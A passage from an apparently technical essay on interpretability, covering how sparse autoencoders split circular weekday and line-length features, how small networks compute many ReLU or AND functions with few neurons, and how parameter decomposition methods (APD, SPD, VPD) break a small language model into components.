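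The "Einstein" latent is less clear. A model that knows facts about Einstein has to distinguish him from other famous German scientists, so it may well have some computation specific to him. It may also use the "German" part of his representation just as it does for other people. Leask and colleagues' experiments measured reconstruction error and the relation between labels, so they don't show which of these the model does. One could test this by removing only the "German" part of the latent, then the whole latent, and comparing the model's answers. If answers about his nationality depended only on the "German" part but answers about relativity needed the whole latent, "Einstein" would be a good unit for explaining the answers about relativity but too broad for explaining those about nationality.

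## Days of the week: a circle described as separate points

The "Einstein" latent may combine several features, but a single feature can also be spread over several latents. Days of the week are the standard example. In several language models, the activations for Monday to Sunday lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single direction can represent it. Each SAE latent has only one direction, and the SAE tends to learn a separate latent for each day. Even if every latent is labeled correctly, the list of latents leaves out the order of the days.

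### How researchers found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They first had to distinguish these from groups of ordinary features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent under any rotation, because each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions.

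A few latents could span the circle's plane, but at least two of them would have to be active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected an SAE to learn many latents for one circle, with similar directions. They searched for such groups in three steps:

1. Link every pair of latents whose directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster.
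2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one cluster.
3. Plot the result two dimensions at a time, or score automatically how close it comes to being reducible.

This method found circles for days of the week, months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The three GPT-2 circles were among the best candidates on both automatic scores. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed some.

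### Storing the day and doing the sum

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

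The researchers then trained a linear probe to find the circle in the five largest principal components of the activations. They set the position on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation on the day's token with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as effectively as copying the whole layer from a prompt that named that day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

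This is good evidence that the circle stores the day, but it doesn't show how the model adds two days to it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum, rather than rotating the circle by two-sevenths of a turn. Given "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of the activations that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, the model completed the addition prompt with the predicted sum, such as 14, or sometimes that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month.

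The same 28 neurons in one layer do much of the addition for numbers, hours, days and months. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. In this model, the weekday circle represents the day in the question and, in later layers, the answer, but the addition in between uses other units.

### The cost of seven vectors

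If a receiver knows that the next item is a day of the week and that all seven are equally likely, naming the day takes log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, whether the sender identifies one of seven vectors or one of seven angles. The two methods differ only in their decoders. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a decoder that uses seven separate vectors stores 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 numbers, while one that uses seven angles in a plane stores two vectors and the angles, or 2 × 4,096 + 7 = 8,199 numbers.

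At 8 bits per number, describing the days as a circle saves about 164,000 bits. Spread over 8 billion activation vectors, the number Bricken and colleagues used, this is 0.00002 bits per vector. If the bits for the decoder are left out because the dataset is large, the two descriptions are the same length.

The saving depends on the seven points lying close to a plane. Seven arbitrary points can span six dimensions around their average, and the sender would have to transmit the parts outside the plane or accept their loss as error. If the circle's centre also needs its own vector, the total rises to 12,295 numbers, still less than half as many as seven separate vectors require.

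An ordinary SAE can't use this shorter description, because it has no way to send "weekday" followed by an angle. Its closest equivalent is a set of latents that span the plane. Latents can't be negative, so this might take four, pointing left, right, up and down, and most days would need two of them. The simple formula for SAEs, with the GPT-2 example's 25,000 latents and 7-bit values, gives 21.6 bits for each active latent:

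| Description | Numbers in the decoder | Bits to name a day |
|---|---|---|
| Seven vectors | 28,672 | 2.81 |
| A plane and seven angles | 8,199 | 2.81 |
| SAE, seven latents, one active | 28,672 | 21.6 |
| SAE, four latents, two active | 16,384 | 43.2 |

The SAE figures are higher partly because they include picking out the weekday latents from all the others. Within the SAE's code, counting the decoder favors the plane only at first. Seven latents take about 98,000 more bits to store than four, but they save 21.6 bits each time a weekday appears, so their total is shorter after about 4,550 weekdays.

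If the code allows planes and the total description length includes the decoder, the shortest description contains the circle. So the failure here comes from the choice of code class or from leaving out the decoder, not from MDL itself. This is a limited defence of MDL, since someone had to think of allowing planes. The block codes in *Structuring Sparsity* are one general way to allow them.

### Counting the characters in a line

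Describing the days of the week as a circle replaces only seven separate points. A model that predicts where lines break in fixed-width text must track many more values. It receives tokens, not characters, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using text they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

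They began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of them followed the character count. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. At most counts, two features were active at once, which suggested that the ten together traced a continuous curve.

The researchers then averaged the activations at each of the 150 counts. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between these averages, and within them the counts formed a twisting curve. The ten features reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. (A straight-line probe had also predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit did not mean that the model stored the count along a line.)

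Two causal tests supported the six-dimensional description. Removing the subspace greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the activation's position in the subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve also helps explain how the model detects that a line is about to end. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, compare the character count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. These heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and they respond strongly when the end of the line is near. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the space left. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the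 comparison would only multiply them, and the product has no natural threshold at the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that both accounts can be true but that the geometric one is simpler. The discrete account imposes what they call a "complexity tax" because it breaks the computation into many small pieces and interactions. A rough count suggests that most of this added complexity is in the interactions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions (chosen for illustration), a separate vector for each of 150 counts would take 614,400 numbers. Ten features take 40,960, and six directions plus six coordinates for each count take 25,476, so the ten features are a fairly short description of the activations. But if ten more features represented the width, explaining one attention head would mean covering 100 pairs of features, while the geometric account describes a single rotation.

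The researchers still needed the discrete features in practice. They had first tried using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. However, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that automatic labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

### Larger dictionaries and curved features

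If more latents can always describe a curve slightly better, a larger SAE may spend them there instead of on new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling gradually as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. ("Manifold" is the general term for a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.)

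They modelled an SAE as dividing N latents among features. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature that receives n latents falls as 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were ordinary on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

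Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. They suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the latents of published Gemma SAEs are active. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 for those frequencies, and in their formula the slope is −(1+α), which would make α negative. Their main reason for optimism is a different experiment, in which the points also varied in distance from the centre, as real features vary in strength. Extra latents then stopped helping after about two per dimension, or four for a circle.

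SAEs trained on a language model seem to fall between these extremes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and tested how many latents were needed to reconstruct known curves and surfaces. The reconstructions kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions each shape occupied. The latents neither formed a compact group spanning the shape nor divided it cleanly into separate regions. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and others the decade.

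This would also help explain why retrained SAEs disagree, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. Dividing the curve also makes it harder to recover. For days, colours and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that clustering latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not group the right latents together. Statistics about which latents were active together worked better.

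Curvature may limit accuracy as well. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) compares 844 SAEs across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and relates their errors to the dimension and curvature of the activations. Six layers had SAEs with enough different dictionary sizes to estimate the error that would remain however many latents were added. Across those layers, this error followed the same geometric ordering. Six layers is a small sample, and the evidence is correlational.

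### Seven points may be enough

The case for the circle is weaker if nothing meaningful lies between the days. Engels and colleagues found some sign of continuity, as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but disputed that interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

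The researchers also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps between days either. They mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it from one day to the other. When the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened close to the output, which may explain why other experiments had suggested a continuous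 circle.

Gupta and colleagues are cautious about this last test because low sensitivity may not identify the states a model normally uses. They also point out that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to a continuous feature like colour.

Their findings don't change the code-length calculation, which uses only the seven angles. But they support using seven latents for some purposes. Someone who wants to detect mentions of Tuesday, or replace Tuesday with Friday, needs only the seven points. The same may be true of weekday arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, where the addition needs a number for each day and doesn't rotate the seven-day circle. For line breaks, a list of points works less well, because the attention heads rotate the whole curve.

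## One hundred functions in fifty neurons: a compressed network without one unit per function

In the cases so far, researchers compressed something and then asked whether the pieces of the short description were real parts of it. A designer can also make a network itself compact by giving it fewer neurons than functions to compute. If the network still computes every function, it can't have a separate neuron for each one.

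In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small network of this kind to test attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network's weights into components. The network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Later work suggests that it probably did not, but that a very similar network does when trained with a different measure of error.

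### Storing features and computing functions

The function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a ReLU to the sum. Everything else these networks do is linear.

The superposition described so far, such as Elhage and colleagues' pentagon of features, concerns storage. Computation in superposition means applying more nonlinear functions than the network has neurons. This is harder because a neuron can only apply its ReLU to a sum. If two inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, a neuron that adds them outputs 0, while separate ReLUs would output 0.5 and 0. Inputs can therefore share a neuron only if they are rarely active together. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues distinguished storage from computation in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024)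 and designed a network by hand that benefits from such sharing.

Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the number of neurons needed to store m features can grow as slowly as log m. But to compute m functions, with the inputs and outputs also in superposition, the number must grow at least as fast as √(m log m) for a broad class of tasks. The proof uses description length. One of the tasks is to rearrange the inputs in any order the weights specify. There are 100! possible orders for 100 inputs, so the weights must contain at least 525 bits to distinguish them. This minimum applies to the weights as a whole, and the bits need not divide into a separate group for each function. The growth rates also don't determine whether 50 neurons are enough for 100 particular functions.

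### The baseline of 0.0833

In Braun and colleagues' model, each of 100 inputs is 0 except for 1% of the time, when its value is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network must output x + ReLU(x). A direct path carries x around the neurons to the output, so the 50 neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

The obvious solution is to give one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. An ignored function has a squared error of x² when its input is positive, which averages 1/3, and no error when its input is negative, because the correct ReLU output is then 0. Half of active inputs are positive, so an ignored function has an average error of 1/6 when its input is active. The 50 functions with neurons have no error, so the average over all 100 functions is 0.0833.

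The trained network had a lower loss than this, and it did not favour any half of the inputs. When an input was 1, the correct output was 2 and the network gave about 1.6, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 of the missing 1. The response was similar for all 100 inputs, and each neuron contributed to several of them. The 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 functions between them.

Braun and colleagues called the result "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition". They suspected that it depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but they could not establish this.

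### How the network beat the baseline

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the direct path. The original model places its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and reads the outputs along the same directions. Random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, but they typically overlap by about 0.03. Each output of the direct path therefore contains its own input plus a little of all the others, and the neurons can reduce the error by cancelling these unwanted contributions.

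The researchers showed that this model is equivalent to a simpler one with no direct path, in which the neurons learn the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

Here M is a 100 × 100 mixing matrix that contains the corrections for the leaks. Writing the task this way let the researchers change M without changing the rest of the task.

The network beat the baseline on sparse inputs when M contained random numbers, but not when M was set to 0. As the typical size of these numbers increased from 0, the loss fell until they reached about 0.03, then rose again. To test whether the mixing merely helped training find a good solution that would work without it, the researchers trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on clean targets. Its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

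A smaller invented example shows how mixing can lower the loss. A network has two inputs but only one neuron, and M adds 0.3 of each input to the other's output. When the first input is 1, the target is (1, 0.3), and when the second is 1, it is (0.3, 1). A neuron that responds equally to both inputs can write 0.65 to both outputs, for a squared error of 0.245 in either case. Without mixing, the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the neuron can do no better than write 0.5 to both outputs, for an error of 0.5. Mixing also adds an error of 0.09 when an input is −1 and the neuron is off, but the average error over positive and negative inputs still falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. The neuron still gives the same output whichever input is active, so it has not computed two separate functions.

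The weights of the full model suggest something similar. Bhagat and colleagues looked at the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The neurons read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. The network preserved about 50 directions well and largely lost the rest, with a sharp drop between them. In the two-input example, the eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is the sum of the inputs, which the shared neuron reads.

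The full model is less extreme than the example, because each input still affects its own output. Several neurons together represent each input at about 70% of its proper strength. The network computes a compromise between the 100 ReLUs and the mixing.

### What the clean targets can prove

No network of this design could have beaten the baseline by a meaningful amount with M at 0, although Bhagat and colleagues argue that one really computing in superposition should have. The network's output is always a weighted sum of 50 fixed patterns, one for each neuron, so it can vary in only 50 of the 100 output dimensions. When one input is active with a value of 1, the 100 possible targets lie along 100 perpendicular axes, and their squared distances from any 50-dimensional space through the origin add up to 50. The average squared error is therefore at least 0.5, which is what a network gets by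 computing 50 functions and ignoring the other 50. Inputs that are active together can lower this limit, but by less than half a percent when each is active 1% of the time.

So a network that shared its neurons among all 100 functions could at best match the baseline on clean targets. The experiments with M are strong evidence that the mixing produced the better score, but the failure to beat 0.0833 without mixing isn't evidence against sharing. The analysis of the weights is more informative about what the neurons do.

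Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully worked out how the trained model operates. Since its weights seemed to follow M, they tried to build a network from M alone. They used a semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. This network beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths, but its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse.

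They also point out that 0.0833 is the right baseline only for clean targets. A network that computed 50 ReLUs and ignored mixing as strong as the original model's would have a loss of about 0.12. The original comparison therefore used a baseline calculated for a different target from the one the network was trained on.

### Many small errors or a few large ones

Training on squared error does little to favour sharing neurons between functions, because one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1. If each error is raised to the fourth power instead, the single large error still adds 1, but the 100 small errors add only 0.01 in total. Minimising fourth powers should therefore favour a network that computes every function with a small error over one that leaves out half of them.

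Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the direct path, which also removed the mixing, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each input was active 2% of the time. Under L² loss, which is the average squared error, the network learned half the functions and ignored the rest. It learned all 100 about equally well under L⁴ loss, which is the average fourth power of the error.

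The standard deviation of the error across functions, divided by the average error, measures how evenly the errors were spread. This ratio was 0.999 for L² loss and between 0.028 and 0.046 for each of the five higher powers tested, from 2.5 to 8. The loss therefore doesn't have to use the fourth power, as long as it weights large errors more heavily than squared error does.

A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has about 28 times the L⁴ loss of the trained network. By squared error, though, the trained network can't be noticeably better than this baseline, because its output is still limited to 50 dimensions. It makes small errors on all the functions instead of large errors on half of them. The trained network does much better in the researchers' comparison of squared errors for individual functions, but that comparison includes only cases where the function's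 own input is positive. It leaves out the small amounts that leak into the outputs of inactive inputs. Whether the network "computes 100 functions" therefore depends partly on how much error one accepts.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, repeated the comparison between losses with their own networks. They calculated how much interference remained under the best linear readout of each network's input weights. With 100 inputs and 50 neurons, the L⁴ networks were within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum, while the L² networks had about 19 times the minimum. But untrained random weights were within 2% of the minimum, so low interference alone doesn't show that training has found a clever arrangement.

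Trained and random weights differed more clearly on a stricter measure. Borobia and colleagues calculated the largest number of inputs that could be active at once with a linear rule still able to detect each one, even in the worst case. The average results correspond to four inputs for L⁴ training, three for random weights and none for L² training. L⁴ training's relative advantage over random weights shrank from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400.

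### A binary code over neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the L⁴ network shares its neurons. The weights from inputs to neurons fall into two clear groups, around 0.34 and −0.02. Each input has large weights to only five, six or seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords.

Suppose that input 7 has the codeword {1, 4, 9, 20, 33} and input 12 has {4, 15, 21, 38, 47}. If input 7 is positive, its five neurons become active, and output 7 adds up their activity. The combination of the five identifies input 7, although no single neuron does. Output 12 also uses neuron 4, but its other four neurons are inactive, so it receives only about a fifth of the signal. Small corrections elsewhere in the output weights can reduce that fraction further. If input 7 is negative, its neurons stay almost inactive, as a ReLU requires.

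To check that the codeword identifies the input, the researchers moved the activity that one input produced on its codeword to another input's codeword of the same length. For every such pair, the strongest output belonged to the second input. The input weights almost entirely determine the output weights, which closely match a scaled pseudoinverse, the standard way to undo a linear map as nearly as possible. Replacing the output weights with this pseudoinverse increased the loss by only 15%.

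The network's outputs are consistently too small, at about 0.81 of the correct value. Shrinking every output is useful because it also reduces interference, which occurs when an active input leaks into the outputs of inputs that share its neurons.

These observations lead to a very short description of the network. It consists of the codewords and three numbers, which are the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the pseudoinverse. The researchers built networks from this recipe, using both the trained codewords and codewords of their own:

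| Network | L⁴ loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, balanced, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 functions computed and 50 ignored | about 28 |

"Balanced" means that every codeword has the same length and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The best designed networks had between 1.1 and 1.2 times the trained network's loss, slightly lower than the recipe's loss with the trained codewords. The choice of neurons for each input therefore matters little, provided the codewords don't overlap too much.

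This description is much shorter than a list of the weights. The trained network has 10,000 weights, which take 80,000 bits at 8 bits each. Choosing five to seven neurons out of 50 takes 21 to 27 bits, so all 100 codewords take 2,100 to 2,700 bits, and the three numbers add only 24 bits. The receiver must also know the recipe, and the description is inexact and raises the loss by 13%.

Someone who needed only a network that worked equally well, not a description of this one, could replace the list of codewords with a program that generates balanced codewords with small overlaps. That description would include the general rule but not the assignment of functions to neurons.

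The weights within a codeword vary, and making them equal increases the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of this variation. The rest is unexplained. The researchers also trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons and found that its errors were spread evenly, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

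### Every neuron contributes to every output

Each neuron in the L⁴ network still helps compute only about a tenth of the functions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a network whose neurons are shared much more widely. The network has to report, for every pair of inputs, whether both are active, a task Hänni and colleagues introduced as the Universal-AND problem. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs. Newgas used 1,000 neurons in the main experiments and made exactly three inputs active at a time.

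The network learned two main weights for each neuron, one positive and one negative, apparently assigned to inputs at random. Typical values were 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, and ignoring the third active input, their activities are:

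| Neuron group | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| (+, −) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (−, +) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (−, −) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combined output adds the (+, +) and (−, −) rows, subtracts the other two and multiplies the total by 4. The result is 1 only when both inputs are active. Other active inputs disturb individual neurons, but the output averages over many neurons in each group, which reduces this noise.

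Every neuron belongs to one of the four groups for each pair, so it contributes to all 4,950 outputs. It may be in the (+, +) group for one pair and the (−, −) group for another. Newgas reports that the network doesn't form separate circuits even when it has enough neurons to give each pair its own. One likely reason is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

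This is a problem for methods that look for a small set of connections responsible for each function. Removing most of the connections to isolate one AND would remove much of the averaging that makes it accurate.

The experiment is a simplified case in which the inputs and outputs are not in superposition and the output layer is very large. The sharing also depends on sparsity. When about ten inputs were active at once, the network began to shift to cruder solutions. Training may not be essential to the circuit. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the output layer, the output weights followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights gave a lower loss than other random weights, but only by a constant factor.

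The same neurons can also compute other functions of a pair. Adding the (+, −) and (−, +) rows, subtracting twice the (−, −) row and multiplying by 20/3 gives the xor from the earlier two-bit table, which is 1 when exactly one input is active. With the same hidden layer, the output weights determine whether the network computes "and" or "xor".

### When a function has no neuron of its own

There are several different reasons why a search for one unit per function might fail in such networks.

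A network may compute a function without having a local unit for it. In the L⁴ network, switching off one neuron disturbs 10 to 12 functions, so neurons are poor functional units. Codewords are better units, because moving activity from one codeword to another changes which output is strongest. In the Universal-AND network, each output depends on all the neurons, so even a codeword would not be a small part of the network. Both networks still follow rules short enough to explain in a few sentences.

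A researcher may also have failed to find a unit that exists. Someone who inspected the L⁴ network one neuron at a time would see each neuron respond to about 11 unrelated inputs and might conclude that the network was disorganised, even though the 100 codewords were there. A failed search is evidence about the network only if the method could have found the kind of unit the network uses.

Or the network may not compute the supposed functions separately at all. This probably explains much of what Braun and colleagues observed, since the better score came from fitting the mixing matrix. Every output follows its own input to some extent, so we can't say that their network computes no ReLUs. But the loss is not evidence that the network contains 100 cleanly separated computations to search for.

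The weights can make these situations harder to distinguish. In the L⁴ network, each input has its own 50 weights to the neurons, and each output has its own 50 weights from them. Setting one input's 50 weights to zero removes its function and leaves the others intact, so the weights separate the functions even though the neurons do not. But this separation comes from how the designer connected the network. An L² network that ignores half its inputs has the same 100 groups of weights, but 50 of them do almost nothing.

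## A language model's weights: short descriptions of computation

The designer of the L⁴ network arranged its weights into one group per function, but nobody arranges a language model's weights this way. Parameter decomposition tries to find similar groups in a trained network by splitting its weights into parts that each implement one mechanism. Like a sparse autoencoder, it looks for a description that uses only a few parts for each input. It also includes a causal test, which rules out some very short descriptions that explain nothing.

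### Four requirements

A network's weights form one long list of numbers, and there are infinitely many ways to write that list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a sum with four properties:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
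- Each component is as simple as possible.

In practice, the method splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each one has a read direction and a write direction. It measures how much of the read direction an activation vector contains and outputs that amount of the write direction. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

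Any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original network could have had. An SAE instead replaces part of the original network with a different, usually wider network, which may compute its output differently.

### One made-up component per input

To show why the third requirement is necessary, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. It has one invented component for each input, which gives the network's output on that input when no other component is present and counts as important only on that input. A final component, equal to the original weights minus all the invented ones, never counts as important. The components add up to the original weights, and each input needs exactly one of them. But anyone who knew the network's outputs could invent such components without looking inside the network, and they would not describe what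 the network does on new inputs.

A tiny invented network shows how the third requirement excludes the table. The network takes two numbers and returns them unchanged, and its data are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The natural decomposition has two components, "copy the first number" and "copy the second number". The input (1, 1) uses both and the other two inputs use one each, so the average is 1.33 components per input.

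The lookup table keeps those two components for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). For (1, 1), it adds a third component that outputs the average of the two numbers in both places. The leftover component is then the negative of the third. Each input now needs only one component, so the table gives the shorter description of each case. These are the outputs for (1, 1) with different components switched on:

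| Components switched on | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Third only | (1, 1) |
| All four | (1, 1) |
| Third and first | (2, 1) |
| Third and leftover | (0, 0) |

The table passes if we check only the "important" component or only the complete set, but it fails on the combinations in between. The natural decomposition passes every check. For example, when the input is (1, 0), "copy the second number" copies a 0, so it adds nothing however strongly it is switched on.

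The same requirement lets us combine explanations of separate inputs. If one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, the network should handle both inputs correctly when both sets are present. The lookup table also fails this requirement, because its first and third components together turn (1, 0) into (1.5, 0.5).

The causal test isn't enough by itself either. An undivided network passes because it counts as a single component that every input needs, which leaves nothing to remove. The search for a short description gives a reason to divide the network, and the causal test limits which divisions are acceptable.

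A full two-part code would also rule out a large lookup table, because it would count the bits in the components. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 28 million weights outside its token embeddings. If each invented component had only 3,072 numbers, enough for two rank-one pieces of a 768 × 768 matrix, the table would contain more numbers than the network after about 9,100 inputs. A penalty on the number of components used per input does not account for this growth. Even the full count would not identify the right components, because the undivided weights would also be shorter than the table.

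### From attributions to adversaries

Twenty components can be removed in about a million combinations, or infinitely many if partial removals are allowed. Nobody can check them all for a real network, and successive methods have sampled them in different ways.

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), aimed to minimise the description length of the components that the network uses on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the top k and trained their sum to match the original network's output, so it tested one combination of components per input. It also penalised components that had high rank or spread over more layers than necessary.

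Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, identified three problems with APD. Each component takes as much memory as the entire network, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents and trains a function to predict each one's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so one with g = 1 stays intact and one with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises changes in the output, and it penalises high values of g so that the function marks as many subcomponents as possible as removable.

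SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in every toy model its developers tried, including some that APD could not handle. One of the toy models was the 100-function network, but later work has questioned its supposed mechanisms.

Random sampling can easily miss harmful combinations. If the output changed only when 20 particular subcomponents were above half strength and 20 others were below it, a random draw would hit such a combination about once in a trillion attempts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random draws alone, an optimiser could still find combinations that made its predictions worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains against both random draws and an optimiser that searches for the most damaging strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

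VPD also adds a penalty to discourage subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs. If the jobs occur on different inputs and fit into one rank-one matrix, separating them doesn't reduce the number of subcomponents in use. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such combined jobs in some decompositions, where a subcomponent's job seemed to depend on whether the activations pointed along its read direction or against it. The penalty is roughly f × log₂(1 + f) for a subcomponent that matters on f tokens. A subcomponent that matters on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of about 9,970, while two that matter on 500 each have a total of about 8,970, so splitting it lowers the penalty.

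The justification for the logarithm in VPD's penalty is description length. Rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent do harm more often, so the sender has to transmit its numbers more precisely. But the penalty would reward splitting a single general mechanism just as much as separating two jobs. Only the causal test prevents such a split, so the test matters more in VPD than it would under a plain sparsity penalty.

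### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They started with 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, and about 10,000 were still in use after the decomposition was trained. Each token required an average of 205 of these, or about 2%.

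This is a short description of what happens on one token, but not of the whole network. Each subcomponent has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. The 10,000 subcomponents in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The 205 that matter on an average token contain fewer than 800,000, less than 3% of the original.

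Accuracy depended on what happened to the rest. The last column in this table gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant subcomponents removed | 2.94 | 12% |

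If the unimportant subcomponents had no effect, the last three rows would be the same. A loss of 2.94 is still respectable for a description that covers all the layers at once. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 16-million-latent SAE that reduced GPT-4's performance to the equivalent of 10% of its training while replacing only one layer, though they warn that this measure may not be comparable across models.

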